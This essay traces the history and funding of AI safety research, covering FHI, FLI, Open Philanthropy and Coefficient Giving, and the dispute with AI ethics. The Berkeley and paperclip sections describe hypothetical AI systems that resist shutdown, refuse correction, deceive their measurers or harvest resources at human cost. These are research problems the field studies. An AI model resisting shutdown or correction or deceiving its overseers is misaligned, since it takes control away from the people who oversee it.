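Some of the work was useful to people with no interest in the far future. In 2010 Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg published a paper on very small risks, such as the chance that a particle accelerator destroys the planet. A safety assessment gives the probability of disaster on the assumption that its own reasoning is sound. The full probability has two parts:

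P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose an assessment puts the risk at one in a billion, but one such assessment in a thousand contains a serious mistake, and the risk would be one in ten thousand if this assessment were one of them. The possibility of a mistake then adds a risk of one in ten million, a hundred times the published figure. Below a certain point, lowering the estimate further hardly changes the overall risk, and it is more useful to ask how often such assessments are wrong.

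AI became FHI's main subject almost by accident. Bostrom started a book on existential risk in 2009, but the chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became its own book, *Superintelligence* (2014). It was a bestseller. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it, and Musk soon donated to FHI. Sam Altman, who had just taken over the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it the best thing he had seen on AI risk. In October 2015 Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee. The book's readers included people who could found companies or make large donations, and FHI's income rose as a result.

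| Period | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2012 | Martin's school at Oxford | £1.3 million |
| 2012–2014 | The same school, for work on future technology | £1.2 million |
| 2013–2016 | Amlin | £0.9 million |
| Before 2016 | Private donors | £0.76 million |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute grants | $1.8 million |
| After *Superintelligence* | European Research Council | €2 million |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | £1.6 million |
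| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | £13.3 million |

The 2018 grant was about three times the total that Martin's school, Amlin and the private donors had given before 2016. It was also the largest donation in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy. But many AI practitioners doubted that there was any real science in AI safety, and FHI's researchers responded by publishing at AI conferences. In 2016, for example, Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind published a paper on learning systems that an operator can interrupt without teaching them to avoid interruption.

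At its peak FHI had around 40 staff, as well as interns, summer fellows and visitors. From 2018 it paid young researchers to spend two years there and supported doctoral students from nearly every division of the university. Frickel and Gross had this kind of recruitment setting in mind, and MIRI had never had anything like it. FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became the first executive director of a sister centre at Cambridge, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Allan Dafoe's group on AI governance became FHI's largest team and then an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Jan Leike, Owain Evans and Katja Grace, who contributed to later alignment and forecasting research, all worked at FHI.

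### The freeze and the closure

In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy stopped FHI from hiring staff or raising money. Much of the 2018 grant stayed unspent. The governance group left the university in 2021. Sandberg says it did so to escape the faculty's restrictions. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

Sandberg describes these years as a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". His colleagues invented a unit of administrative work, the Oxford, equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. More seriously, the bureaucracy prevented the expansion of a project led by Jan Kulveit that had forecast the first wave of COVID-19. A donor offered money to extend the forecasts to the whole world,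 but the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid outside software engineers.

Oxford has put much less on record. The university told the Oxford Times that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI after doing so. It acknowledged the institute's contribution and said it expected researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue the work. Bostrom said the reason he heard was a lack of capacity to manage FHI. The faculty's chair declined to speak to Ough, so nearly all the detail comes from people who lost their jobs or their institute.

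Even so, some of that detail supports the faculty's side. FHI had grown larger than its host, and most of its researchers were not philosophers. FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, which left the faculty with the monthly bill. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that in his time FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021. In his resignation letter, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership and criticised him for neglecting his staff and the university. Sandberg himself lists the failure to invest in university politics among FHI's mistakes.

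In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for a 1996 email in which he had claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. The university suspended him, investigated, and concluded in August that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere. The affair damaged FHI's reputation and left it without a director for months, but it could not have caused the freeze, which had begun more than two years earlier. Bostrom reported that the university denied the affair was connected to FHI's closure.

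Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, suggested a simpler explanation to Ough: philosophers valued papers in prestigious journals, whereas FHI valued ideas that might improve the world. The Global Priorities Institute, a second Oxford institute with similar interests, provides a partial test of this explanation. It opened in 2018 and published steadily in leading philosophy journals, and Ough cited it as proof that an institute of this kind could survive the faculty's bureaucracy. But it also closed, at the end of July 2025. The institute gave no reason in its closing notice, so little can be inferred from the coincidence, except that conventional publications evidently did not guarantee survival.

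Oxford's name helped FHI gain access to the United Nations and Parliament, and the staff valued it so much that they were reluctant to leave even when staying had become nearly impossible. In return, the university controlled FHI's appointments and bank account. By 2018 FHI had a generous donor that let it choose its own questions, which would have seemed like independence to its staff in 2008, but the money was of little use once the faculty would not let the institute hire. The faculty could decide whether the research continued, but it seems to have had little interest in the conclusions. Neither Sandberg nor Ough reports that it ever tried to suppress or alter a finding.

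### Puerto Rico and the first grants

FHI tried to bring AI risk into a university through philosophy. The attempt to bring it in through computer science began in January 2015 at a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, organised by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a new Boston nonprofit whose president was the physicist Max Tegmark. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, reported that Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype and of FLI, had paid for it. According to FLI's *AI conference* (2015), the organisers admitted no journalists and allowed nobody to share a talk without the speaker's permission. Professors could therefore take the subject seriously there without attracting press coverage. Staff of Open Philanthropy attended, and thought that several prominent people who had shown no earlier interest left taking the risk more seriously.

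FLI followed the conference with an open letter that called for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". Research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft signed, as did DeepMind's founders. The wording presumably attracted signatures because few engineers would disagree with it. Musk then pledged $10 million, saying that the agreement among leading researchers had persuaded him.

Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, announced the first awards that July. Nearly 300 teams had applied, and 37 were to share about $7 million. Musk's pledge supplied about $6 million and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. A later Future of Life Institute page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, lists the total as $6.5 million. MIRI had never had supporters as prominent in the field as some of the winners, who included Tom Dietterich and Francesca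 Rossi, then the presidents of two of the main AI societies, and Manuela Veloso, a past president of one of them.

Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) described the programme as the first to explicitly seek mainstream academic work on AI safety. The funder was pleased with the result but noticed some problems. FLI capped overheads, the share of a grant that a university keeps for buildings and administration, at 15%, and some applicants didn't know whether they were supposed to negotiate this with their institutions. FLI also advised finalists that requests below $100,000 had a better chance. Several strong groups withdrew between the two rounds, possibly because a small grant didn't justify a long application. Few of the winning projects dealt with deep learning, which was about to become the dominant approach in AI.

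It also left much of the money with people who already believed in the cause. FHI's researchers received $1.8 million, roughly a quarter of the total, and Daniel Dewey, an FHI research fellow, was closely involved in running the competition. Open Philanthropy disclosed its own ties to applicants, including friendships, former jobs and a shared house. It judged that the review panel had favoured neither the mainstream nor the existing safety community. That may well be right, since in 2015 almost anyone qualified to judge such proposals knew the people writing them. Even so, these ties meant that the grants conferred less academic standing than money from strangers would have.

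The projects FLI funded varied widely. One team wanted to model the steps by which people might build superintelligence. Another planned a one-day meeting in Washington on AI and jobs, and a third studied how a program that writes other programs could infer what its user meant. Defining the subject broadly gained FLI allies, but this meant paying for some research that had little to do with catastrophe.

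### Stuart Russell's centre

The most important ally was Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor of computer science who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. In 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence there, with $5,555,550 over five years from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy wrote in *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) that it knew of no mainstream academic of similar seniority who was more focused on these risks. Russell's partners, at Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan, were also established professors. Even so, the funder saw only a 50% chance that two years later the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation in the field.

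Much of the centre's early research concerned inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward and the machine learns behaviour that earns it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from human behaviour and infers the reward that would explain it. Russell proposed that a machine should remain uncertain about what people want and treat what they do as evidence of it.

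He and his Berkeley colleagues applied this to an old worry, that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Suppose a robot has a plan that is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to its owner. If the robot acts at once, the average gain is 2. If it switches itself off, the gain is 0. If it proposes the plan and leaves the off switch alone, the owner will allow the plan if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so the average gain is 5. As long as the owner chooses this way, letting the owner decide is never worse on average than acting at once or switching off, whatever the plan's possible values. A robot that is unsure of a plan's value therefore has a reason to let its owner decide.

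The result assumes that the owner can tell a good plan from a bad one and that the robot is uncertain. As the robot grows more confident, the benefit of deferring shrinks towards zero. Philosophers had worried about the off switch for years without stating the conditions so precisely, and critics could now say which one was unrealistic.

### From paperclips to vases

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared in June 2016, a few months before the Berkeley centre opened. Its six authors came from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They argued that researchers could study AI accidents productively without invoking superintelligence, and they suggested experiments for each of the five problems they described. The first, negative side effects, restated a philosophical argument as a machine learning problem.

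In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined an AI that runs a factory and has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. If it is clever enough, it turns first the Earth and then much of the observable universe into paperclips or the means of making them. Changing the goal to exactly a million paperclips doesn't help, because the AI can never be quite certain that it has counted correctly and can always use more resources to check. People die in this scenario because they are made of useful matter and might interfere.

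In the version from *Concrete Problems*, a simulated agent earns a reward for moving a block across a room full of vases. The reward depends only on the block, and the shortest route goes through the vases. The researcher subtracts a penalty for changing the room:

total reward = reward for the task − λ × change to the surroundings

The number λ sets how heavily the agent is penalised for a change. If change is measured against the room as it was at the start, the agent may be penalised for something a person does, and so have a reason to prevent it. It is better to compare the room with how it would have been had the agent done nothing. The researcher then keeps the task the same, rearranges the obstacles in every trial, and counts broken vases to see whether the agent has learned to be careful in general or has only memorised one room.

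The experiment keeps Bostrom's central point, that a powerful optimiser whose goal mentions only one thing is indifferent to everything else. It also lets a doctoral student show within days that a proposed penalty doesn't work, which no one could do with the paperclip story. But the vase is only an obstacle, with no material the agent can use, and nobody in the experiment is trying to turn the agent off. The agent cannot discover that it could avoid the penalty by deceiving whoever measures the change, and the researcher can start another trial if it breaks everything.

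The translation into machine learning therefore left out opposition between a system and the people in charge of it, as well as harm that cannot be undone. A perfect score on the vase problem would be weak evidence about the danger in Bostrom's factory example. In 2015 FLI had funded work on both halves of the problem, with one project on harmful side effects and another on "corrigible" agents, which do not resist attempts to correct their goals. *Concrete Problems* did not include resistance to correction among its five problems. Russell's group did work on this harder half, and some years later so did Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at the Global Priorities Institute, who first published on the shutdown problem in a philosophy journal and then helped train simple agents to test a solution.

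### The dispute with AI ethics

While safety researchers were looking for a place in computer science, another group was studying how AI systems were already affecting people in areas such as hiring, policing and lending. This field became known as AI ethics and has had two peer-reviewed conferences of its own since 2018. The two groups soon came into conflict. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe the dispute as a struggle over scarce attention, public awareness, preparedness and funding.

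The best argument on the ethics side is that the harms its researchers study have victims one can interview and causes a company could remove this year, yet a catastrophe nobody has observed took priority largely because a few rich donors cared about it. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) reports that critics have also blamed the safety field's ties to effective altruism for a uniform outlook that shuts out other people, and its technical focus for pushing complicated social effects aside. The dispute over the word "safety" follows from this. If the word refers mainly to catastrophe, which is not how any hospital uses it, a company can test a medical chatbot for knowledge of biological weapons and call it safe, even if it gives some groups of patients worse advice than others.

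Safety researchers argue, with good reason, that waiting for documented harm works if society can learn from the first victims and repair the damage. It fails if nobody can recover from the first serious case, because the evidence then arrives too late. Somebody therefore has to start early, on indirect evidence, and ordinary academic incentives will not encourage many researchers to do so. Remedies for present harms do not necessarily help either. An audit that finds no bias in a hiring program is little evidence that a far more capable system would behave well when it could get away with behaving badly.

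These arguments mostly address different questions. One is about how the money and the word came to be distributed as they are, and the other is about whether the subject deserves any money. Both could be correct, and I suspect most people outside the dispute would accept much of each. The division was not inevitable, since in 2015 a single FLI programme paid for research on superintelligence, autonomous weapons, economic disruption and systems that explain their decisions.

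AI safety and AI ethics researchers seldom argue in print. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers, about half from each field, and had a language model score how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined its concerns with its own. They classed 95.4% as disengaged. They define disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but a paper gets the lowest score just for never mentioning the other field, so the figure is a better measure of silence than of hostility. Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 acknowledged the other field but kept to their own approach, 59 tried to connect the two, and 32 attacked the other field. Ethics papers were more likely to attack, and safety papers were more likely to respond in the other two ways. The study also found that the fields share concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

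### The 2023 statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on deep learning. Hinton had left Google earlier that month so he could speak freely.

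Their support made it easier to raise the subject without embarrassment. In 2014, a student worried about extinction could cite a philosopher and a charity, but a sceptical supervisor could reply that neither had built a neural network. That reply no longer worked after May 2023. Governments also had leading scientists to consult. Britain held an international summit on AI safety in November 2023, and Bengio went on to chair the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence for governments.

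The sentence contained no argument, mechanism or probability. Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, rejected the danger, so an appeal to prestige alone could support either side. Critics in AI ethics suspected that the company heads had signed to direct regulators towards future machines and away from products already on sale. This suspicion is fair for the executives, but it does not fit Hinton well, who had just given up his job, or Bengio, who was a professor in Montreal.

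Hinton said that the abilities of recent language models had changed his mind about how soon machines might surpass people. The same models also impressed ministers and journalists directly, so it is difficult to say how much of the change in 2023 came from the scientists' standing and how much from the technology that had alarmed them.

### Peer review and research norms

AI safety research gained prestige without gaining the usual institutions of an academic field. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh gathered papers on AI ethics and safety in 2025, they could take the ethics papers from that field's two conferences. They found no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to safety, so they took the safety papers from an existing collection and the output of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Safety researchers do publish at general AI conferences, but much of their latest work appears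 as preprints and blog posts. These come out quickly, which helps when the models change every few months, but readers often have to judge a result by who wrote it.

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University examined ten alignment papers to see how much their claims had been checked. Nine discussed their limitations in substance, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its central claim. Navaie coded the papers alone, and with a sample of ten, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%. Even that would be low for a field whose claims may determine whether a dangerous system goes into use. He proposes a code of eight principles, with several levels of disclosure for results that are hazardous or commercially secret. He acknowledges that whoever adopts such a code first would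 be at a disadvantage, because competitors could publish faster.

Another barrier separates researchers who study models from those who study people. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 specialists in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Respondents from all backgrounds valued research with human subjects, but the technical researchers valued it less and collaborated less across disciplines. Many respondents lacked time, money or access to participants. The divide is probably larger in the wider field, because Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference that brings safety and ethics together.

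They point to a precedent in explainable AI, where researchers spent years building tools to show users why a system had reached its decision, assuming this would help people work with it. When others later tested the tools on people, they found that explanations could make users rely too much on the system and make worse decisions. A method for overseeing powerful AI could fail in the same way if nobody studies the overseers.

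### Secure posts

AI risk research gained some of the secure university posts that Frickel and Gross thought a movement needs, mostly by persuading professors who already held them. Russell and his partners had earned their chairs in ordinary computer science, and Bengio had earned his through deep learning. Because these posts were not in AI safety, a department that replaces one of these professors need not choose someone who shares the interest. Even Bengio went outside the university in 2025 to found LawZero, a nonprofit that does safety research.

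Universities gave the movement credibility and a place to train recruits, but much less of the stability they were expected to provide. About 71% of the people Bo and colleagues surveyed worked in academia, but seven of the 17 they interviewed were students, whose positions are temporary.

FHI hired people for two or three years at a time and, by Sandberg's estimate, offered an extension to about 30% of them. He counts this as one of the institute's strengths, because dismissing anyone at Oxford is nearly impossible and short contracts let FHI take chances on unusual people. The short contracts also made the institute easy to close, because the faculty could let the remaining researchers' contracts run out instead of dismissing them.

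## Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving: how one funder built the field

By 2018 Open Philanthropy was the largest donor to MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley, which had little else in common besides their subject. Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld had founded GiveWell in 2007 after working at a hedge fund. Open Philanthropy separated from GiveWell in 2017 and took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune has supplied most of the $7 billion it has given away. Much of this money went to global health and farm animals, and AI risk was an odd cause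 among the several it funded.

### Choosing AI

GiveWell compared charities by how much good they do per dollar. Open Philanthropy wanted to compare whole problems. Effective altruists usually do this by importance, tractability and neglectedness, and one common version multiplies the three:

good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

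The last factor favours obscure problems. Another $1 million increases spending by 10% on a problem that receives $10 million a year worldwide, but by only 0.1% on one that receives $1 billion. Problems that hardly anyone works on can therefore rank above better-funded ones even if the chance of solving them is poor. Alexander Berger, now Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that the reasoning ten years ago was based on a low probability of a very big outcome.

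Nobody can measure the first two factors for a catastrophe that has never happened. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, point out that an environmental charity can count species or test the water, while an AI safety funder has to judge its grants by indirect signs, which depend on a theory of how AI will develop. The formula helps such a funder state its guesses clearly, but it can't replace them with measurements.

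Open Philanthropy also studied how earlier fields had grown. Luke Muehlhauser, who had interviewed Scott Frickel about scientific movements while running MIRI, joined Open Philanthropy and in 2017 published case studies of bioethics, geriatrics, the conservative legal movement and several others. Two served as warnings, because advocates of cryonics and of molecular nanotechnology had sought public support before they had much technical work to show, and scientists in neighbouring fields had turned against them. Open Philanthropy had already seen MIRI's style put off mainstream researchers in a similar way.

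### Training people, then hiring them

In 2015 Open Philanthropy had more money than it could find people to fund. Its grants to centres such as Russell's paid for senior researchers and for places where students could work with them. Student groups, online courses and 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, reached people who had not considered the work. Fellowships then gave the most interested a mentor and a few months' income, and grants to research nonprofits created jobs they could apply for afterwards.

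A small grant from Open Philanthropy helped build the programme now called MATS. When it received the $250,000 in 2019, the programme was a side project of some Stanford students. Its first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 scholars, admits 4–7% of applicants, and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Some of the biggest AI companies and government institutes have recruited a meaningful share of their safety staff from it. Berger, who wrote the letter, disclosed in a footnote that his wife had just joined MATS as a research manager.

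In 2023 the funder asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had most influenced their careers. Without prompting, 60% named a programme or organisation that its field-building team supported. A quarter named a university group, a fifth named 80,000 Hours and 11% named Yudkowsky's writing. The survey left out people who had attended the same groups but gone into other careers, so it cannot show how often the groups lead people into the field. MATS's figure has a similar weakness, since applicants who pass such a selection process might well have found jobs in the field anyway. Still, the individual histories are hard to dismiss. One person went from the careers website to a student group, then through two fellowships, and then applied to Open Philanthropy for a job.

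A single donor built much of the opportunity structure for AI risk research, with funding that ranged from reading groups to salaries. Frickel and Gross had treated such structures as something a movement finds, because they depend on conditions the members don't control. Companies benefited from the donor's spending too, because they later hired people it had paid to train. Coefficient now has to compete with those companies for staff, and Berger wrote that some candidates for its jobs could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at a large AI company. In September 2026 Coefficient launched Project Tailwind, which offers founders of new safety organisations from $200,000 to more than $200 million. It hopes some will leave frontier labs to apply.

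### Thirty million dollars and a board seat

Open Philanthropy's most disputed grant went to OpenAI, which was itself building AI. In March 2017 it recommended giving OpenAI, then a nonprofit just over a year old, $30 million in general support, spread evenly over three years. OpenAI could spend the money as it chose. As part of the arrangement, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other member were to oversee its safety and governance work.

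OpenAI first asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with a larger proposal. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership. It believed that only OpenAI and DeepMind were openly trying to build transformative AI while employing top researchers and advancing the state of the art. It thought that if such AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence on the outcome than any group that only studied the risks. Since nobody could plan well for events ten years away, it seemed wiser to be close to the people who would face them than to back one line of research. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and good basic research.

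The announcement ended by disclosing that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. They lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties matter because Open Philanthropy wrote that it had chosen OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading candidates largely on the basis of its technical advisers' views. The disclosure was honest, but Open Philanthropy's view of OpenAI still depended partly on people who worked there.

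Critics objected to the OpenAI grant at once. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that it was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. This is plausible, since Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI, the Future of Life Institute and Berkeley in 2015 and 2016 came to about $7.2 million. Hoffman suspected that OpenAI did not much need the money and that the two organisations were exchanging approval. Open Philanthropy would have described the grant more favourably, but it did list greater legitimacy for work on AI risk among the benefits it hoped for.

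A harder argument is over what would have happened without the grant. Some in the field believe that it helped OpenAI succeed and so brought dangerous AI closer. Campos and Schiff report the usual reply, that OpenAI would have raised funds slightly earlier or from other donors. The $30 million grant was only 3% of the $1 billion in pledges that OpenAI's founders had announced, but most of the pledged money never came. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that its nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from all other donors, so Open Philanthropy may have supplied as much as a third of the money that did not come from Musk. This weakens the reply for OpenAI's early years, but hardly for the period after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, when gifts of this size stopped mattering.

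One participant in the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* recalled that Sam Altman offered the seat as a friendly invitation and did not suggest that OpenAI needed rescuing. The thread's only comments on the seat's effects were that Karnofsky "was holding space" for safety and governance and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them, and that anyone's influence on a board is hard to prove. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after the Amodeis had left to found Anthropic.

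Open Philanthropy recognised OpenAI's importance early. Its bet that a board seat would bring influence is much harder to defend, because nobody has publicly named an expensive decision that the seat led OpenAI to change. The seat may have given the funder visible responsibility without much power, as in Philip Selznick's account of co-optation.

### The Future Fund

In 2022 the field briefly seemed to have a second funder on the scale of Open Philanthropy. Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund that February. It planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly $1 billion. By September it had committed about $160 million, partly through selected outsiders who each had a budget to grant at their own discretion.

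FTX had been using its customers' money and could not repay them when they asked for it in November. The fund's whole staff resigned on the 10th, warning that it would probably fail to honour many of its promises, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. Grantees who had been promised money had to find it elsewhere, and those who had already received it worried that the bankruptcy estate would ask for it back.

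Open Philanthropy offered to consider projects that had lost their funding, but its own assets had fallen with the stock market that year and it was raising its standards for new grants. If a charity has two donors, each with a 10% chance of failing in a given year, its chance of losing both is 1% if their fortunes are unrelated. If the same crash would ruin both, the chance is 10%, and the second donor adds no protection. Technology shares and cryptocurrency both fell in 2022, though their risks were not identical.

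The field survived FTX's collapse mainly because Open Philanthropy did, but the damage to reputations lasted. Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) described effective altruism as still reckoning with the collapse nearly four years later. Bankman-Fried had been the movement's most famous donor, and many people knew nothing else about it.

### Fellows in Washington

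After ChatGPT appeared, major funders moved quickly into policy. Open Philanthropy already supported the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains people with technical knowledge and pays them to work temporarily in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. In October 2023 Politico reported that Horizon's fellows were working for senators and committees that played a large part in writing AI legislation. Critics told Politico that the network was drawing attention away from bias and other present harms to remote catastrophes. They also said that licensing advanced models, which some members of the network favoured, would protect leading companies with ties to Open Philanthropy.

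Horizon and Open Philanthropy replied that Horizon chooses its fellows independently and does not tell them what policy positions to take, and that the offices decide whom to accept. Congress does lack technical staff, and senators were often choosing between advisers funded by a foundation and advisers funded by companies. Politico reported two months later that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for AI fellows in the Senate through a scientific society.

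These replies deal well with the charge that somebody was giving the fellows orders, but they are weaker on selection. A funder that has already paid for the student groups, courses and careers advice doesn't need to instruct anyone, because many of the qualified applicants will already share its concerns. This did not necessarily give the funder control of policy. In January 2025 a new president revoked his predecessor's main order on AI on his first day in office, which would be surprising if the funder controlled the government.

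Berger defended the wider practice to Smith, saying that philanthropy can pay for technical experts before governments are ready to regulate, and that regulators might later hire them. His argument is sensible, though he assumes that a private foundation can judge which expertise a future regulator will need.

### Does the community check its own ideas?

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang, examined the intellectual effects of all this recruiting in their 2024 study of AI safety. They treated the field as an epistemic culture, meaning the shared habits and institutions through which a group produces what it counts as knowledge. They described four sites where this happens: online community-building through forums and careers advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. They argued chiefly that building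 the community and producing knowledge reinforce each other. For example, a student might read on a forum that powerful AI may be close, change careers, and then write research for the forum's readers, some of whom are deciding whether to change careers themselves.

In 2022 the Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for an argument that substantially changed its estimates of when advanced AI would arrive or how dangerous it would be. Few foundations pay people to argue that they are wrong. But an entrant could win the largest sums only by changing the fund's own probabilities, so the community was still judging its critics.

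Berger's letter cites an index by Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, as evidence that AI progress shows no sign of slowing. Six months later, Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gave faster progress as a reason to spend more and announced $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. Coefficient is therefore funding some of the measurements it uses to justify its budget. This doesn't make the measurements wrong. Anyone can test a new model, and forecasters who expected rapid progress have so far been more accurate than those who didn't.

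But particle physicists also recruit students and publish for one another. Ahmed and her colleagues described one community in depth and did not study parallel ones such as AI ethics, so their study cannot show that AI safety is more closed than other young fields. The evidence is mixed for the stronger claim that recruitment protects weak ideas from criticism. Hinton and Bengio came to AI risk from deep learning and had built their careers without the forums. Berger worked at the funder for years while doubting that AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought, and still became its chief executive. In 2016 the funder's own reviewers severely criticised MIRI's papers, but the funder later increased its grants to MIRI.

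A second study, *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025), examines how effective altruists claim the authority to direct research. The three researchers combined projects on tropical diseases, cultured meat and AI safety. The AI safety project drew on 46 interviews in California and England, to which they added 15 more. They argue that claims to scientific and technical expertise are central to how the movement justifies its giving. For example, one effective altruist who ranked research on neglected tropical diseases included malaria, tuberculosis and HIV, although specialists had coined the term to distinguish other diseases from those three. He had studied philosophy, politics and economics and had never worked on tropical disease.

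The people Taillandier and colleagues interviewed were aware of the problem. "So, everybody is self-taught," one said of the movement's main advocates, though he or she thought they had largely made up for it. Another called the large expected values in arguments about the far future "magic numbers". The researchers therefore describe a movement that argues over its own methods, while Ahmed and her colleagues emphasise its cohesion. These descriptions can both be true, because the people who argue with each other every day do so on the same website.

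The remark about self-taught advocates fits the founders better than the researchers who followed. Amodei, Christiano and Russell had conventional training in science or computing. In 2026 Coefficient made its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, to Resolution, a new alignment organisation under the machine learning researcher Geoffrey Irving. It also gave $10 million to help the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman found an institute to draw mathematicians into the field. Tsimerman's grant took 12 days from the first conversation. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker investigating it, and the job notice *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* says generalists would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year. Amateurs no longer do most of the research, but relatively few people, some of them without research training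 in AI, choose which experts to fund.

### One funder's share

No series of yearly totals for Coefficient's AI grants uses the same definition throughout. Campos and Schiff give a cumulative figure, the 2023 estimate comes from a forum overview that Longterm Wiki quotes, and the later figures come from Coefficient itself.

| Period | What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2023 | Grants for the field, cumulative | $330 million |
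| 2023 | AI safety | about $46 million |
| 2024 | Technical safety, security and field-building | $168 million |
| 2025 | The same | $351 million |
| August 2026 | The same, in one month | $352 million |
| 2026 | The same, expected for the year | over $1 billion |

The wider definition probably explains part of the jump between 2023 and 2024. Funding has actually grown since then, and in August 2026 alone Coefficient committed more than in the whole period up to 2023.

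The best estimate of Coefficient's share of philanthropic AI safety funding comes from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a list of funders last updated on 1 November. The amounts listed for 2025 add up to roughly $566 million, of which Coefficient gave $409 million, or 72%. For 2026 the list implies a total of about $1.85 billion, with 54% from Coefficient. These figures are rough because some money is counted twice when one funder gives it to another, and Coefficient's 2025 total includes a fund that also supports other causes. The list excludes company budgets and government spending.

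Coefficient's falling share suggests that grantees have more choice, but Moskovitz's money also reaches them by other routes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund began with money from Jaan Tallinn, who had paid for the Puerto Rico conference, but Moskovitz supplied $29 million of the $63 million it recommended in its main 2026 round. Individual grantees can also depend on him more than they appear to. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names five principal supporters of that research nonprofit and presents their number as a sign of independence. Yet Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* records a single Coefficient grant of $28.7 million over three years, which suggests that the other four contributed little of the total.

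A dominant funder shapes a research agenda most through what it doesn't fund. In October 2025 Open Philanthropy appealed for more donors in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, partly because Good Ventures was not well placed to support some areas and organisations. Research in those areas can easily become "undone science", which people in the field want and which may be quite cheap, but which doesn't appeal to the one donor who could pay for all of it. In his letter, Berger also warned about funders who think they have all the answers and treat grantees almost like subcontractors. Project Tailwind will test how well Coefficient avoids this, because it publishes a list of the initiatives it wants people to start.

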